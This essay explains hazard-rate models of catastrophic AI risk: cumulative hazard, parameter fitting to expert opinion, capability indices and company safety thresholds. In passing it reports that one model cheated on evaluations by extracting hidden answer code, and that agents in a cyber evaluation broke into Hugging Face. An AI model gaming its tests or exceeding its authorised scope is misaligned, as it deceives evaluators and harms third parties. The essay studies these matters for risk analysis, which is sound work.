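# Hazard-rate models of catastrophic AI risk without calibrated parameters

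## Hazard rates and the probability of catastrophe

A hazard-rate model describes a disaster by its hazard rate, the chance that it strikes at each moment given that it has not struck yet. Actuaries use such models for deaths and engineers use them for machine failures, and both can estimate the rate from thousands of past cases. Economists have now applied the same mathematics to a catastrophe caused by advanced AI, usually with a rate that rises as AI systems become more capable. Because no AI catastrophe has happened, whoever builds the model must take the rate from expert opinion or simply assume it. The formulas then turn that input into a probability that can look like a measurement. Readers need to know the mathematics, which is brief, to judge how much of the answer comes from it and how much from the input.

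### From a rate to a probability

The hazard rate, λ, is the chance of catastrophe per unit of time, given that it has not happened yet. The textbook section *Hazard function* starts with the probability that an event strikes someone within a short window, given that it has not struck them yet. It then divides this probability by the length of the window and shrinks the window towards zero. The division makes λ a rate, with a unit such as "per month".

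If λ is 0.01 per month, the chance of surviving one month is about 0.99. The chance of surviving a year is the product of the chances of surviving each month, given survival of the months before it. This is 0.99 to the twelfth power, or 0.886, so the probability of catastrophe within the year is about 11.4 percent. This figure is slightly too high because the calculation uses monthly steps, while the danger acts continuously. Using shorter steps corrects the error.

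Cut the period into very short slices of length Δ. The chance of surviving the slice at time t is 1 − λ(t)Δ, and the chance of surviving the whole period is the product of all these terms. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum. For a small number x, ln(1 − x) is very nearly −x, and the error vanishes as the slices shrink, so the logarithm of the survival probability is minus the sum of all the λ(t)Δ. That sum is the cumulative hazard, H: the hazard rate added up over the period, or the area under the curve of λ plotted against time. Undoing the logarithm gives

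survival probability = e^(−H)

probability of catastrophe, P = 1 − e^(−H)

At a constant hazard rate of 0.01 a month, the cumulative hazard H over a year is 0.12 and the probability of catastrophe P is 11.3 percent. P depends only on H, the area under the hazard-rate curve, so eleven months at a rate of zero followed by one month at 0.12 give the same probability.

| Cumulative hazard H | Survival probability | Probability of catastrophe |
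|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 99.0% | 1.0% |
| 0.12 | 88.7% | 11.3% |
| 0.64 | 52.7% | 47.3% |
| 1.386 | 25.0% | 75.0% |
| 3.00 | 5.0% | 95.0% |

When H is small, it nearly equals the probability P, so treating the two as the same causes little error. The error is larger further down the table, where H is larger. For a mishap that can recur, such as a burst pipe, H is the average number of bursts in the period, which can be 1.4 or 3. P is the chance of at least one burst, which never reaches 100 percent.

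The hazard rate can also exceed 1. In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, Gan (2026) models an AI developer whose hazard reaches 1.20 a month just before the end of a period of very fast progress. A probability of 120 percent would be impossible, but this is a rate, and a rate can exceed 1 just as a car can travel at 120 kilometres an hour without covering 120 kilometres. The same hazard can be written as 14.4 a year or about 0.04 a day. If the rate stayed at 1.20 a month for a full month, H for that month would be 1.20 and the probability of catastrophe about 70 percent. Without any safety research in the scenario, Gan puts the final rate at 5.6 a month. A full month at that rate would leave about a 0.4 percent probability of survival.

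### A worked example

Suppose a capability index measures how capable the most advanced AI is, starting at zero and rising by one unit a year. The hazard is zero until the index reaches the capability threshold of 2 units in year 2. From then on, the yearly hazard rises by 0.02 each year, reaching 0.02 at year 3 and 0.04 at year 4. These numbers are invented to keep the arithmetic easy and are not forecasts.

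Plotted against time, the hazard is flat at zero for two years and then climbs in a straight line, so the area under it is a triangle. By year T the triangle has a base of T − 2 years and a height of 0.02(T − 2). Half of base times height gives

H(T) = 0.01(T − 2)²

At year 10 the base is 8 years and the height is 0.16 a year, so H is 0.64. The survival probability is e^(−0.64), or 0.527, and the probability of a catastrophe at some point in the first ten years is 47 percent. (Stopping the count at year 10 is itself a choice, and another stopping date would give another answer.)

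Adding up the yearly hazard rates gives 64 percent, which overstates the probability of catastrophe by 17 points because the sum also counts further catastrophes in histories that have already had one.

The figure of 0.16 is the hazard at year 10 if no catastrophe has happened by then. Seen from year 0, the risk at year 10 is 0.16 multiplied by 0.527, the probability of getting that far safely, which gives about 0.084 a year. A regulator in year 10 needs 0.16, while an insurer writing a ten-year policy at the outset would use 0.084 for that date.

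The economics paper *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) uses the same basic shape in a model of two rival AI firms. The hazard is zero when the leading firm's capability is at or below a safety threshold. Above the threshold the hazard is positive, and it never falls as capability moves further ahead of the threshold. It may also jump at the threshold. The threshold rises at a steady rate as safety work and institutions catch up. The example above has a fixed threshold and no jump.

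### What counts as catastrophe

The formula is the same whatever the event is, so each modeller has to define what counts as a catastrophe, and their definitions differ.

In *Existential Risk and Growth*, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024) define catastrophe as human extinction, or an equally complete and permanent loss of human welfare, from any man-made cause. Their hazard rate therefore includes engineered pathogens and nuclear war as well as AI, so it cannot be used in a model of AI alone. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* defines catastrophe as an irreversible loss of human control over AI, which people might survive. Fudenberg and Koh define it as any event that permanently ends both firms' profits, and they count no other harm to the firms. Taken literally, their definition would include a permanent worldwide ban on both firms' products after a bad accident, even if everyone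 were alive and well.

A wider definition of catastrophe can only raise the hazard, because it adds ways for the event to occur. A statement such as "the hazard is 2 percent a year" therefore means nothing until someone defines the event, and comparing two such statements is misleading if they define it differently. The definition must also specify when the event counts as having happened, because the hazard is the chance of catastrophe given that it has not happened yet. That condition is easy to check for extinction but may be much harder to check for loss of control, which could in principle be complete some time before anyone noticed.

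A probability of catastrophe also depends on the period it covers and the conditions it assumes. Gan adopts a 75 percent probability from the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit research group, and notes that others put the risk lower, citing a 25 percent forecast of takeover by misaligned AI by 2100. The 75 percent applies to the takeoff period, which the Project defines as the time from AI that fully automates coding to AI that dominates top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks, and it assumes that this period runs at full speed. The 25 percent covers all the time to 2100, including futures in which the takeoff period never comes or comes slowly. Two forecasters who agree on everything could therefore give these different numbers.

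### Two meanings of "calibrated"

Papers in this field often describe their models as calibrated, and readers from outside economics are likely to find the word more reassuring than they should.

Economists calibrate a model by choosing parameters that make it reproduce certain targets. In most of economics, the targets are measured quantities, such as the share of national income that goes to wages. Calibration has a different meaning in weather forecasting, where forecasts are calibrated if, for example, it rains on about 30 percent of the days given a 30 percent chance of rain. Checking this requires a long record of forecasts and outcomes.

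The worked example shows how easily the economist's procedure can fit the model to an opinion. The threshold stays at year 2 and the count still ends at year 10. If an expert puts the probability of catastrophe over those ten years at 25 percent, H must equal −ln(0.75), or 0.288. Since H at year 10 is 32 times the yearly rise in the hazard, the rise must be 0.009. If a gloomier expert says 75 percent, H must be 1.386 and the rise 0.043. Each version of the model matches its target exactly but has no more support than it had before, because its one free parameter was set to reproduce the expert's opinion.

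The published models are more complex, but their overall level of danger comes from this same step. Gan (2026) acknowledges this in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, where a table separates targets borrowed from the AI Futures Project, inputs that Gan assumes (such as compute doubling every six months) and parameters solved for so that the model meets the targets. Gan describes the numbers as a scenario and adds that "they are not estimates of any lab's capabilities or of catastrophe risk". *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), which applies the same hazard model to restraint between countries, includes a similar warning. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026), which uses a model of the same family, refits its parameters for each of several different judgments about the risk and obtains a complete set each time.

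Fitting of this kind can still reveal inconsistent judgments. In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, Gan assumes that competing labs put half of their computing power into making models more capable, and solves for how strong commercial rivalry must be to produce that share. No solution exists if the probability of catastrophe at full speed is below about 11.8 percent. A modeller who believed both that the probability was lower than this and that labs put half of their computing power into capabilities would have to give up one belief or change the model. This tests only whether assumptions are consistent, so assumptions that pass may still be false.

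These models are at best calibrated in the economist's sense, meaning that their parameters are chosen to match target values, and those targets are less firmly established than the ones economists normally use. No one has tested the models as forecasters would, by comparing predicted probabilities with how often the predicted events occur.

### From pollution to AI

The practice of making a hazard depend on something a planner controls comes from environmental economics. *Regulating Activities with Catastrophic Environmental Effects* (Cropper, 1976) considers cases such as radioactive waste and the erosion of the ozone layer, where the harm stays small up to some critical level and then arrives all at once. Existing models of pollution assumed that damage grew smoothly. In Cropper's model, society consumes a good that adds to a stock of pollution, and can spend resources on cleaning it up.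 If the stock reaches a critical level, which is random, society's welfare drops to what it would be with no consumption. The planner's decisions affect the probability of catastrophe by changing the stock, but they don't determine whether a catastrophe happens.

Standard pollution models usually had a single best long-run level of pollution, but even Cropper's early model could have two candidates, one cleaner and one dirtier, with the choice depending on the initial level of pollution. In some cases it had none.

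In that first model, society can recover by reducing pollution. Clarke and Reed (1994), in *Consumption/pollution tradeoffs in an environment vulnerable to pollution-related catastrophic collapse*, studied an irreversible collapse whose risk never falls as pollution becomes more concentrated. With capability in place of pollution, their model is close to the AI models of 2026. Two years later Tsur and Zemel, in *Accounting for global warming risks*, assumed that a definite level of atmospheric pollution triggers the catastrophe but that people do not know what that level is, whereas Cropper had treated the catastrophe as inherently random. If the trigger is fixed, the world can safely stay at a level it has already reached without harm, and only going higher is dangerous. If catastrophe can happen by chance at any moment, staying at the same level is dangerous too.

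Trammell and Aschenbrenner apply the approach to technology in general, with a hazard that depends on how advanced technology is. Gan, who cites the environmental papers as precursors, adds a second stock, safety knowledge, which lowers the hazard. The research that produces this knowledge competes with capability research for computing power.

Much of the AI work dates from 2026, when slowing the most advanced AI became an active policy question. Axios' *First look* (2026) reported that in July the AI Futures Project proposed delaying superintelligence to 2040. In September Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, called for "pacing the frontier", meaning slower gains in capability so that safety research and institutions could catch up. In a paper dated later that month, Fudenberg and Koh report that the heads of several rival firms voiced support and that more than 1,300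 computer scientists signed an open letter, while critics warned that government intervention might mainly protect the incumbents. Fudenberg and Koh ask when profit-seeking firms would slow down without being forced to. Gan asks what a regulator could promise if it forced firms to slow down: a cap on the monthly hazard, a limit on the delay, or both.

These questions have the same form as Cropper's, but capability is harder to measure than her pollutants. Pollutants are physical substances, so a planner who does not know the critical level of one can still measure how much has built up. Capability has no natural unit, so a modeller who wants the hazard to depend on it must first decide what to count.

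## Measuring capability and placing the threshold

Whatever a modeller counts, the model also needs a formula that turns the count into a hazard. In choosing one, the modeller assumes whether danger begins at some level of capability and how fast it grows from there. The papers by Fudenberg and Koh and by Gan use four shapes for this formula between them.

### Four shapes of hazard

In the formulas below, C is the capability index and C* is the capability threshold.

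With a jump, the hazard is zero up to C* and constant at λ₀ above it. This suits a danger that depends on a single ability, such as copying oneself onto outside servers, which a system either has or lacks. Making the system ten times better at everything else would not raise the hazard.

The earlier worked example uses a linear hazard, λ = κ(C − C*). In this model, a system just past the threshold is barely dangerous, and each further unit of capability raises the hazard rate by the same amount.

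A concave hazard, such as λ = a√(C − C*), rises steeply at first and then flattens. This shape would be right if the hard part for an AI system were escaping its developer's control, and extra skill after that changed the hazard little.

An exponential hazard, λ = be^(kC), has no threshold, so even weak systems carry some danger. Each additional unit of capability multiplies the hazard by the same factor. This form makes sense if abilities reinforce one another, for example if a system that plans better also gets more out of its coding and persuasion skills.

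The table extends the worked example, in which the index rises by one unit a year and the threshold is 2. All four shapes have a hazard of 0.02 a year when the index reaches 3, and the exponential hazard doubles with each unit the index rises.

| Shape | Yearly hazard at index 10 | Probability of catastrophe within ten years |
|---|---|---|
| Jump | 0.02 | 15% |
| Concave (square root) | 0.057 | 26% |
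| Linear | 0.16 | 47% |
| Exponential | 2.56 | 97.5% |

Over the first three years, the four shapes give probabilities between 1.0 and 2.5 percent, so three years without a catastrophe would provide almost no evidence about which shape is right. The large differences all come later, at capability levels nobody has seen yet.

### Concave or exponential

In Fudenberg and Koh's model, the hazard above the threshold is λ₀ + φ(D), where D is the distance between the leading firm's capability and the threshold. The function φ starts at zero and is concave. Setting φ to zero leaves only a jump at the threshold. Setting λ₀ to zero and φ to κD gives the straight line, which is concave, though not strictly. Fudenberg and Koh use concavity to prove that faster safety progress makes firms more willing to hold back, but they offer no evidence from AI systems that φ is concave. The slopes are also illustrative.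 One figure uses a slope of 4.8, and another uses 6.41, which they chose to fall in the region that the figure illustrates.

Gan's index spans the takeoff period, from 0 at the full automation of coding to 1 at the period's end, with no threshold in between. When development runs at full speed, the danger per unit of capability is b·e^(κF), where F is the index and κ is 2 ln 3. Since e^(2 ln 3) is 9, a small step near the end is nine times as dangerous as an equal step at the start. The factor at the midpoint is 3, so the second half of the range holds (9 − 3)/(9 − 1), or three quarters, of the total danger. Gan chose κ to produce that share.

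This exponential gives the hazard per unit of capability gained. The monthly hazard also depends on how many units the developer gains in a month, and in Gan's scenario that speed rises 28-fold. Together the two factors raise the monthly hazard about 250-fold, from 0.0047 to 1.20, with speed contributing more than the exponential.

The two papers measure capability differently, so comparing their hazard curves directly would show little, but both hazards can be compared over time. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, the capability of a firm racing at full speed rises above the threshold at a constant rate, so doubling the time since it crossed the threshold can at most double the hazard. Under Gan's formulas, the hazard is about 0.018 a month halfway through the 18-month takeoff period and 1.20 at the end, nearly 70 times as much. The disagreement is therefore about the world and would remain whatever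 units were used for capability.

The shape of the hazard curve, which nobody has estimated, also matters for anyone who wants to stop partway. If the hazard flattens early, halting a little above the threshold leaves most of the monthly danger in place. On Gan's curve, halting three months before the end of the takeoff period avoids most of the danger of the full run, although the halted system still carries some each month.

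### Hours or doublings

In *General capability*, Lewis (2026) argues that AI capability has no scale like Celsius, where one degree is the same difference in temperature anywhere on the scale. Every available measure tracks something related to capability but not identical to it, so equal steps on the measure may not be equal steps in capability. That is acceptable for ranking systems, but a hazard formula needs equal steps because it subtracts the threshold from the capability index and multiplies the difference.

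The most widely discussed measure comes from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines the 50 percent time horizon as the length of task, measured by how long it takes a human expert, at which METR predicts that an AI agent will succeed half the time. In June METR (2026) tried to measure this horizon for GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, and found that the model cheated more often than any other public model it had tested in the same set-up. On one task, the model extracted hidden source code that stated the expected answer. METR estimated a horizon of 11.3 hours when it counted cheating as failure and more than 270 hours when it counted cheating as success, but it considers neither figure robust.

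Suppose, for illustration, that a modeller places the threshold at 8 hours. The modeller can express the horizon's excess over the threshold in hours or in doublings (the number of times 8 hours must double to reach the horizon).

| METR's treatment of cheating | Time horizon | Excess in hours | Excess in doublings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failure | 11.3 hours | 3.3 | 0.50 |
| Left out of the data | 71 hours | 63 | 3.15 |
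| Success | over 270 hours | over 262 | over 5.08 |

From the first row to the last, the excess grows about 79-fold in hours and about 10-fold in doublings. If the hazard is linear in the excess and is 0.001 a month at the lowest reading, the probability of catastrophe over a year at that rate is 1.2 percent. At the highest reading, the yearly probability is 61 percent if the excess is measured in hours and about 12 percent if it is measured in doublings, although modellers using either measure would describe their hazard as linear above a threshold of 8 hours.

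A modeller can switch from hours to minutes without changing the model by dividing the slope by 60, but switching to doublings changes the model unless the formula is rewritten too. If h is the horizon in hours and d is the number of doublings above 8 hours, a hazard of κ(h − 8) equals 8κ(2^d − 1), which is exponential in d. Calling a hazard curve "linear" or "concave" is therefore meaningful only if the modeller states the scale.

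The gap widens with time. If the horizon starts at 8 hours and doubles every four months, it reaches 64 hours after one year and 512 after two. During the second year, the excess over 8 hours grows ninefold when measured in hours, from 56 to 504, but only twofold when measured in doublings, from three to six.

The statistical case for measuring capability in doublings comes from how METR estimates time horizons. Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons* explains that METR fits a curve that predicts a model's success on a task from the logarithm of the time a human needs, and equal steps on a logarithmic scale are equal numbers of doublings. This makes the logarithm convenient for predicting which tasks a model will complete, but METR's data provide no evidence about whether danger also follows the logarithm.

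The choice of threshold can matter just as much. If the modeller moved it from 8 hours to 12, the 11.3-hour reading would imply no hazard. Even with the scoring settled, GPT-5.6 Sol could be on either side of 8 hours, because METR's 95 percent confidence interval for the lowest reading runs from 5 to 40 hours.

### Candidate indices

METR updated its time horizons in November 2026. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) warn in the full title of *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, cites the news site The Information as reporting that recent models can finish tasks that would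 take a person about a working week, and that this length doubles roughly every 3.6 months. The Newsroom America and Faisal accounts are both second-hand.

The models did much worse where the work called for judgment. METR asked them to design new AI evaluations, and its staff found none of the results useful, Newsroom America reports. A single horizon of about a week therefore describes tasks that a computer can mark, and is a poor guide to tasks that a person must assess. The choice of tasks affects the horizon even within one kind of work. When METR (2026) re-estimated 14 models on a new set of tasks in January, their horizons shifted, though mostly within the earlier margins of error.

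OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that in October the company's agents completed 46 percent of research tasks lasting two to four hours on their own, and 35 percent of those lasting four to eight. A modeller who set the threshold at 8 hours with 50 percent success would report a hazard using METR's tasks, which put the horizon of current models far above 8 hours, but none using OpenAI's internal work, which puts it below. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, takes the company data as a sign that benchmarks greatly overstate what AI can do in practice, partly because benchmark designers prefer tasks with clear-cut answers. This is a fair objection to using the horizon as a measure of useful research, but it has less force for danger, since some dangerous tasks, such as breaking into a computer, also have a clear-cut result.

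Epoch AI's Epoch Capabilities Index combines many benchmarks into a single score, so it doesn't rely on one set of tasks. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* reports scores of 166 for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, 164 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 and 162 for GPT-5.6 Sol. The scale's zero point and the size of a point are conventions, so a model that scores 166 is not "2 percent more capable" than one that scores 162. A modeller can place a threshold at 170, but that score doesn't correspond to any particular ability, and the argument for choosing 170 over 180 would have to come from outside the index.

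By contrast, the endpoints of Gan's index describe abilities that bear directly on losing control of AI, and an outside assessor could in principle check whether a system has them. The index has no test for values between the endpoints. Gan's full-speed path reaches 0.5 after 15.1 months because of the assumed equations for research speed, and no experiment could show that a particular system is at 0.5 rather than 0.4. Today's systems are probably not yet on the index. On their own, OpenAI's agents succeed at only 25 percent of tasks that involve writing code to run and serve its models, far short of fully automating software engineering.

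All these indices describe what a system can do, but the hazard also depends on who can use it and what safeguards surround it. OpenAI announced in *GPT-6 Astra* that the model would go to a limited set of organisations first and reach all of ChatGPT's paying subscribers within days. Its score on any index stayed the same while many more people became able to misuse it. Similarly, a filter that blocks dangerous requests can lower the hazard without changing the model's underlying capability. The indices also omit what a system tends to do with its abilities. METR focused on capability in its June evaluation because it considers capability the more important limit on loss of control for current models, but it expects a model's goals and honesty to matter more as capabilities improve.

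Public scores can also lag behind the strongest existing systems. Zvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that companies hold unreleased models stronger than the public ones. In one extension of their model, Fudenberg and Koh assume that capability creates risk only once a firm deploys it, which would justify using public scores. An incident in July 2026 counts against that assumption. METR's August investigation describes how agents that OpenAI was running in a cyber evaluation broke into the AI company Hugging Face, doing harm without any customer using them.

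### One index for several dangers

Each danger has its own hazard, and the total hazard is the sum of these. A single capability index would be enough if engineered pathogens, cyberattacks and loss of control all became more likely as it rose, but it fails when the underlying abilities grow at different rates.

Suppose two systems are scored on biology and hacking, and either ability becomes dangerous above 8. The first scores 7 on both, and the second scores 4 on biology and 10 on hacking. Both average 7, so a model that applies the threshold of 8 to the average gives them both zero hazard, although the second is 2 points past the threshold for hacking.

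Real systems are uneven in this way. Lee reports that GPT-6 Astra leads overall and sets a record of 170 in mathematics, but scores 164 in software engineering, behind Claude Fable 5.1 at 167. Which of the two is at the frontier depends on whether the danger requires skill in mathematics or in software engineering. Even within AI research at OpenAI, agents succeed on their own at 79 percent of tasks that involve monitoring training runs but only 35 percent of those that involve launching them.

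A single capability index is easier to defend when it covers only one danger. Gan's catastrophe is loss of control, and the index tracks the abilities that Gan expects to cause it. Fudenberg and Koh's wider definition could also include a pathogen or a cyberattack, so their single measure of capability has to cover all of these dangers. It can still show broadly that danger rises as every ability improves, but it cannot identify which ability a regulator should watch, and it may miss the one that crosses its own threshold first.

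### Thresholds in company safety frameworks

AI companies also publish capability thresholds, but these serve a different purpose, so a modeller cannot simply borrow them. Karnofsky (2024), in *A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI*, describes them as parts of if-then commitments. If a model gains a certain ability, which he calls a tripwire, the company must have certain protections in place or delay the model. He noted that, as of 2024, companies had published their tripwires with little explanation of how they arrived at them.

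Karnofsky's criteria for a good tripwire can put it far from the point where danger begins. One is that the protections should be hard to build, because a company can put easy ones in place as soon as a risk looks plausible. A serious danger with an easy remedy would therefore get no tripwire, although it would add to the hazard until someone applied the remedy. Karnofsky also looks for a substantial chance of more than $10 billion in damage, or a nontrivial chance of more than $100 billion. The world could recover from a disaster of either size, and neither comes near human extinction or a permanent loss of control over AI.

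He also lists six separate tripwires across chemical and biological weapons, cyber operations, persuasion, and AI that can work autonomously. This is sensible for deciding on protections, but it doesn't give a modeller a single point to mark on a general capability index.

In *Path to Astra*, published on 1 September 2026, OpenAI named GPT-6 Astra its first model at the Critical level for cybersecurity. Axios reported that OpenAI would limit the full cyber capabilities to a small group of testers. In a hazard model, the danger begins when capability crosses the threshold, but in this case crossing it triggered restrictions meant to keep the danger low. If the restrictions work, GPT-6 Astra may be safer in use than a slightly weaker model that fell short of the Critical level and was released without them.

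Deciding whether a model has crossed such a threshold also takes judgment. METR concluded in June that GPT-5.6 Sol did not meet OpenAI's Critical level for AI self-improvement. METR had no robust horizon measurement, so it relied on the long-term trend and on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared. Zvi quotes Ajeya Cotra of METR as saying that Anthropic appears to have crossed its own threshold for "dramatic acceleration" of AI research. She said this in November, after a METR investigation at Anthropic. Both conclusions are informed opinions about abilities and do not estimate how likely a catastrophe is.

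Anthropic has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons alone, CB-1 for known weapons and CB-2 for novel ones. In its June 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic judged that Mythos 5 had not crossed CB-2, but wrote that the model without its safeguards "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors". A modeller who used CB-2 as the capability threshold would set the hazard from Mythos 5 at zero, which would contradict Anthropic's own statement about uplift.

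## Danger from holding a capability and danger from advancing

A developer whose systems have become dangerous can keep advancing, slow down or stop. The option with the lowest probability of catastrophe depends on whether the danger comes from having a capability or from gaining it. The philosopher Nick Bostrom drew this distinction in *Superintelligence* (2014), and Gan builds it into the hazard rate.

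### State hazard and step hazard

State hazard is danger that accrues each month a given capability exists. The longer an AI model is deployed, the more chances it has to act against its developers' intentions. *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (2022) gives older examples, such as asteroid strikes and nuclear war, whose cumulative probability grows each year even if nothing else changes.

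Step hazard is the danger added by each unit of capability gained, regardless of speed. It comes from training a stronger model whose properties nobody knows yet. If all the danger is of this kind, gaining a unit over ten years is as risky as gaining it over ten months.

Leaving safety research aside, Gan's hazard rate is

λ = h(F) + k(F)·dF/dt

where F is the capability index. The state hazard, h(F), is a rate per month. The step hazard, k(F), is danger per unit of capability, and multiplying it by the speed of progress, dF/dt, turns it into a monthly rate as well. During a pause dF/dt is zero, so the second term disappears and h(F) remains.

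Suppose the hazard from holding a capability, h, is 0.01 a month, the hazard from advancing, k, is 0.10 per unit of capability gained, and a developer gains 0.2 units a month. The total hazard rate is then 0.01 + 0.02, or 0.03 a month. Halving the developer's speed lowers the rate to 0.02 a month. But the developer then needs ten months instead of five to gain one unit, so the cumulative hazard for that unit rises from 0.15 to 0.20.

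### Counting by capability instead of by month

The same thing happens on any path, as a change of variable shows. Cut the path into small gains in capability, each of size dF. At speed v, a gain takes dF/v months. Its state hazard is h(F)·dF/v, which grows as v falls. Its step hazard is k(F)·v·dF/v, and the speed cancels. Adding up all the gains gives the cumulative hazard:

H = ∫ h(F)/v(F) dF + ∫ k(F) dF

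The first integral adds up the time spent at each level, weighted by how dangerous the level is. The second depends only on how far the developer advances.

Gan assumes that at full speed the two kinds of hazard are equal at every moment of the takeoff period. No data support an even split over any other, and the choice matters a great deal. The table varies the share of state hazard while keeping Gan's 75 percent probability of catastrophe at full speed. It also holds safety knowledge at each capability level constant across speeds, although a slower developer would have more time for safety research.

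| Share of state hazard at full speed | Half speed | Full speed | Double speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 75% | 75% | 75% |
| Half (Gan's choice) | 88% | 75% | 65% |
| All | 94% | 75% | 50% |

All three versions match the 75 percent target exactly, so fitting the model to that target cannot help a modeller choose between them. Real incidents might not help either. A modeller could count the July break-in at Hugging Face as step hazard, because companies run cyber evaluations while developing new models, or as state hazard, because OpenAI's agents might have broken in during any month they were running.

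The danger of a pause also depends on when it happens. At the start of Gan's takeoff period, the state hazard is 0.00235 a month, and a year at that rate carries a 2.8 percent probability of catastrophe. Just before the end, the hazard is 0.60 a month, and a single month at that rate carries a 45 percent probability.

### An argument for going faster

The change of variable is also the core of an argument against slowing technology down. Trammell and Aschenbrenner apply it to technology as a whole, starting from these premises:

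- The hazard rate depends only on the level of technology, so there is no step hazard and the date makes no difference.
- Technology keeps advancing without limit and passes each level once.
- When progress speeds up, it does so in every field together.

If the danger comes from holding a capability, faster progress means less time at every level. If the cumulative hazard H is finite, it falls. If H is infinite, catastrophe is already certain. Either way, acceleration does not raise the probability that a catastrophe ever occurs.

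Suppose technology advances one level per decade, and the hazard is 0.02 a year between levels 4 and 6 and negligible elsewhere. The dangerous stretch lasts 20 years, so the cumulative hazard H is 0.4 and the probability of catastrophe is 33 percent. If technology advances twice as fast, the stretch lasts 10 years and the probability is 18 percent.

The dangerous stretch also starts sooner, so people living at the time would see the hazard rise and might blame the acceleration. In their conference slides, Trammell and Aschenbrenner accept that concern for the short term can justify slowing down. (A modeller who stops counting too early can reach the same verdict by accident.)

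Staying at one level of technology is the worst choice under these premises. At a constant hazard of 0.1 percent a year, civilisation has a 37 percent chance of lasting 1,000 years and a 0.7 percent chance of lasting 5,000. Trammell and Aschenbrenner imagine a disaster that returns the world to 1924. The hazard might be much lower than today's, but people would have to live through the nuclear standoffs again, and if the world were set back enough times, one of those standoffs would presumably end in catastrophe.

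The result applies only to progress that stays ahead of the old schedule. If technology jumps ahead and then stalls until the old schedule catches up, the world spends longer at the higher level, and the risk rises if that level is more dangerous. This would happen if an AI developer raced to a dangerous capability and then paused there.

### Whether the danger ever ends

A temporary acceleration lowers the probability of catastrophe only if the total hazard H is finite, which requires the hazard to fall towards zero fast enough. A hazard of 0.1/t in year t falls too slowly, so its total is infinite. A hazard of 0.1/t² adds up to 0.1 from year 1 onwards, which gives a 9.5 percent probability of catastrophe. A permanent acceleration can turn the first case into the second. If the hazard is 0.1 divided by the technology level, catastrophe is certain when the level in year t is t, but not when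 it is t².

If the hazard instead stays above some positive level however far technology advances, catastrophe is eventually certain at any speed of advance, but the speed can greatly affect when it happens. Suppose today's technology carries a hazard of 0.001 a year and everything more advanced carries 0.01. Stopping now would give civilisation an average of 1,000 years before catastrophe, and advancing would give it about 100. Few people would be indifferent between the two. Trammell and Aschenbrenner acknowledge that acceleration can shorten civilisation's life expectancy in this way.

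The idea that humanity is passing through a "time of perils", after which the danger fades, goes back at least to the astronomer Carl Sagan. The philosopher David Thorstad objects that its supporters have mostly asserted it rather than argued for it. Trammell and Aschenbrenner largely agree, and concede that if technology has so far raised the hazard, expecting it to start lowering the hazard may look naive.

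They reply with a model in which society can give up consumption for safety. Technology sets how much people could consume, and a planner decides what fraction x of that they do consume. The hazard is proportional to A^α·x^β, where A is the technology level, so it rises with technology and falls as people give up consumption. While people are poor, extra consumption is worth more to them than extra safety, and the planner lets the hazard rise. As they grow richer, extra consumption matters less and staying alive matters more, so the planner gives up a growing share of consumption. The hazard rises and then falls, a pattern economists call a Kuznets curve. This happens even if the planner cares little about the distant future.

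Survival in this model depends on how quickly extra consumption loses its value, which economists measure with the parameter γ. At γ = 1.5, which Trammell and Aschenbrenner take from macroeconomics, doubling a person's consumption cuts the value of one more dollar to about 35 percent of what it was. They prove that long-run survival is possible only if γ is above 1. They also assume that β exceeds α, meaning that a society could lower the hazard by spending all its new wealth on safety while consuming as much as before. If β did not exceed α, catastrophe would be certain unless consumption fell to zero.

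This provides a mechanism for the time of perils, but it works slowly. In Trammell and Aschenbrenner's illustration, the economy grows by 2 percent a year, and the hazard starts at 0.1 percent a year and peaks about 25 years from now. The probability of surviving from today onwards is about 65 percent, so the cumulative hazard H is about 0.43, and only about 0.03 of that comes before the peak. Under their formula, the hazard eventually falls by 0.4 percent a year, which halves it roughly every 170 years. A sudden ten-year leap in technology would raise the probability of survival by only about 0.7 percentage points. They chose some of these parameters to make the curve easy to see, so the dates are not predictions. Still, rising wealth could not make people much more cautious during Gan's 18-month takeoff period unless AI also made the economy grow far faster.

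According to a *Summary* of his paper *High risk, low reward*, Thorstad objected that an earlier model by Aschenbrenner tied existential risk to consumption, when the most worrying risks plausibly come from technology. Trammell and Aschenbrenner believe their newer model withstands this criticism, and its hazard does rise directly with technology. But part of the objection remains, because the new hazard still falls to zero if people give up enough consumption. It is disputed whether any amount of money would make a very capable AI system safe.

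The planner is also far more sensible than real governments. A commenter in the forum discussion *Existential Risk and Economic Growth* argued that fear of falling behind a rival can drive countries to build dangerous technology no matter how rich they are. Trammell and Aschenbrenner cite Shulman and Thornley's finding that actual policy is far from optimal. They conclude that slowing down would reduce long-run risk only if the policy failure were severe and lasting enough to outweigh the benefits of growth. Such a failure is a serious possibility for AI, since rival companies are developing it and at least two governments regard it as a contest.

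### Slowing one technology

Proposals to pace frontier AI would slow one field, whereas the argument for acceleration is about all fields together. Trammell and Aschenbrenner point out that changing the pace of particular fields can affect risk differently from changing the overall pace. For example, speeding up vaccines while discouraging the tools for engineering pathogens may reduce risk more than any change in the overall pace.

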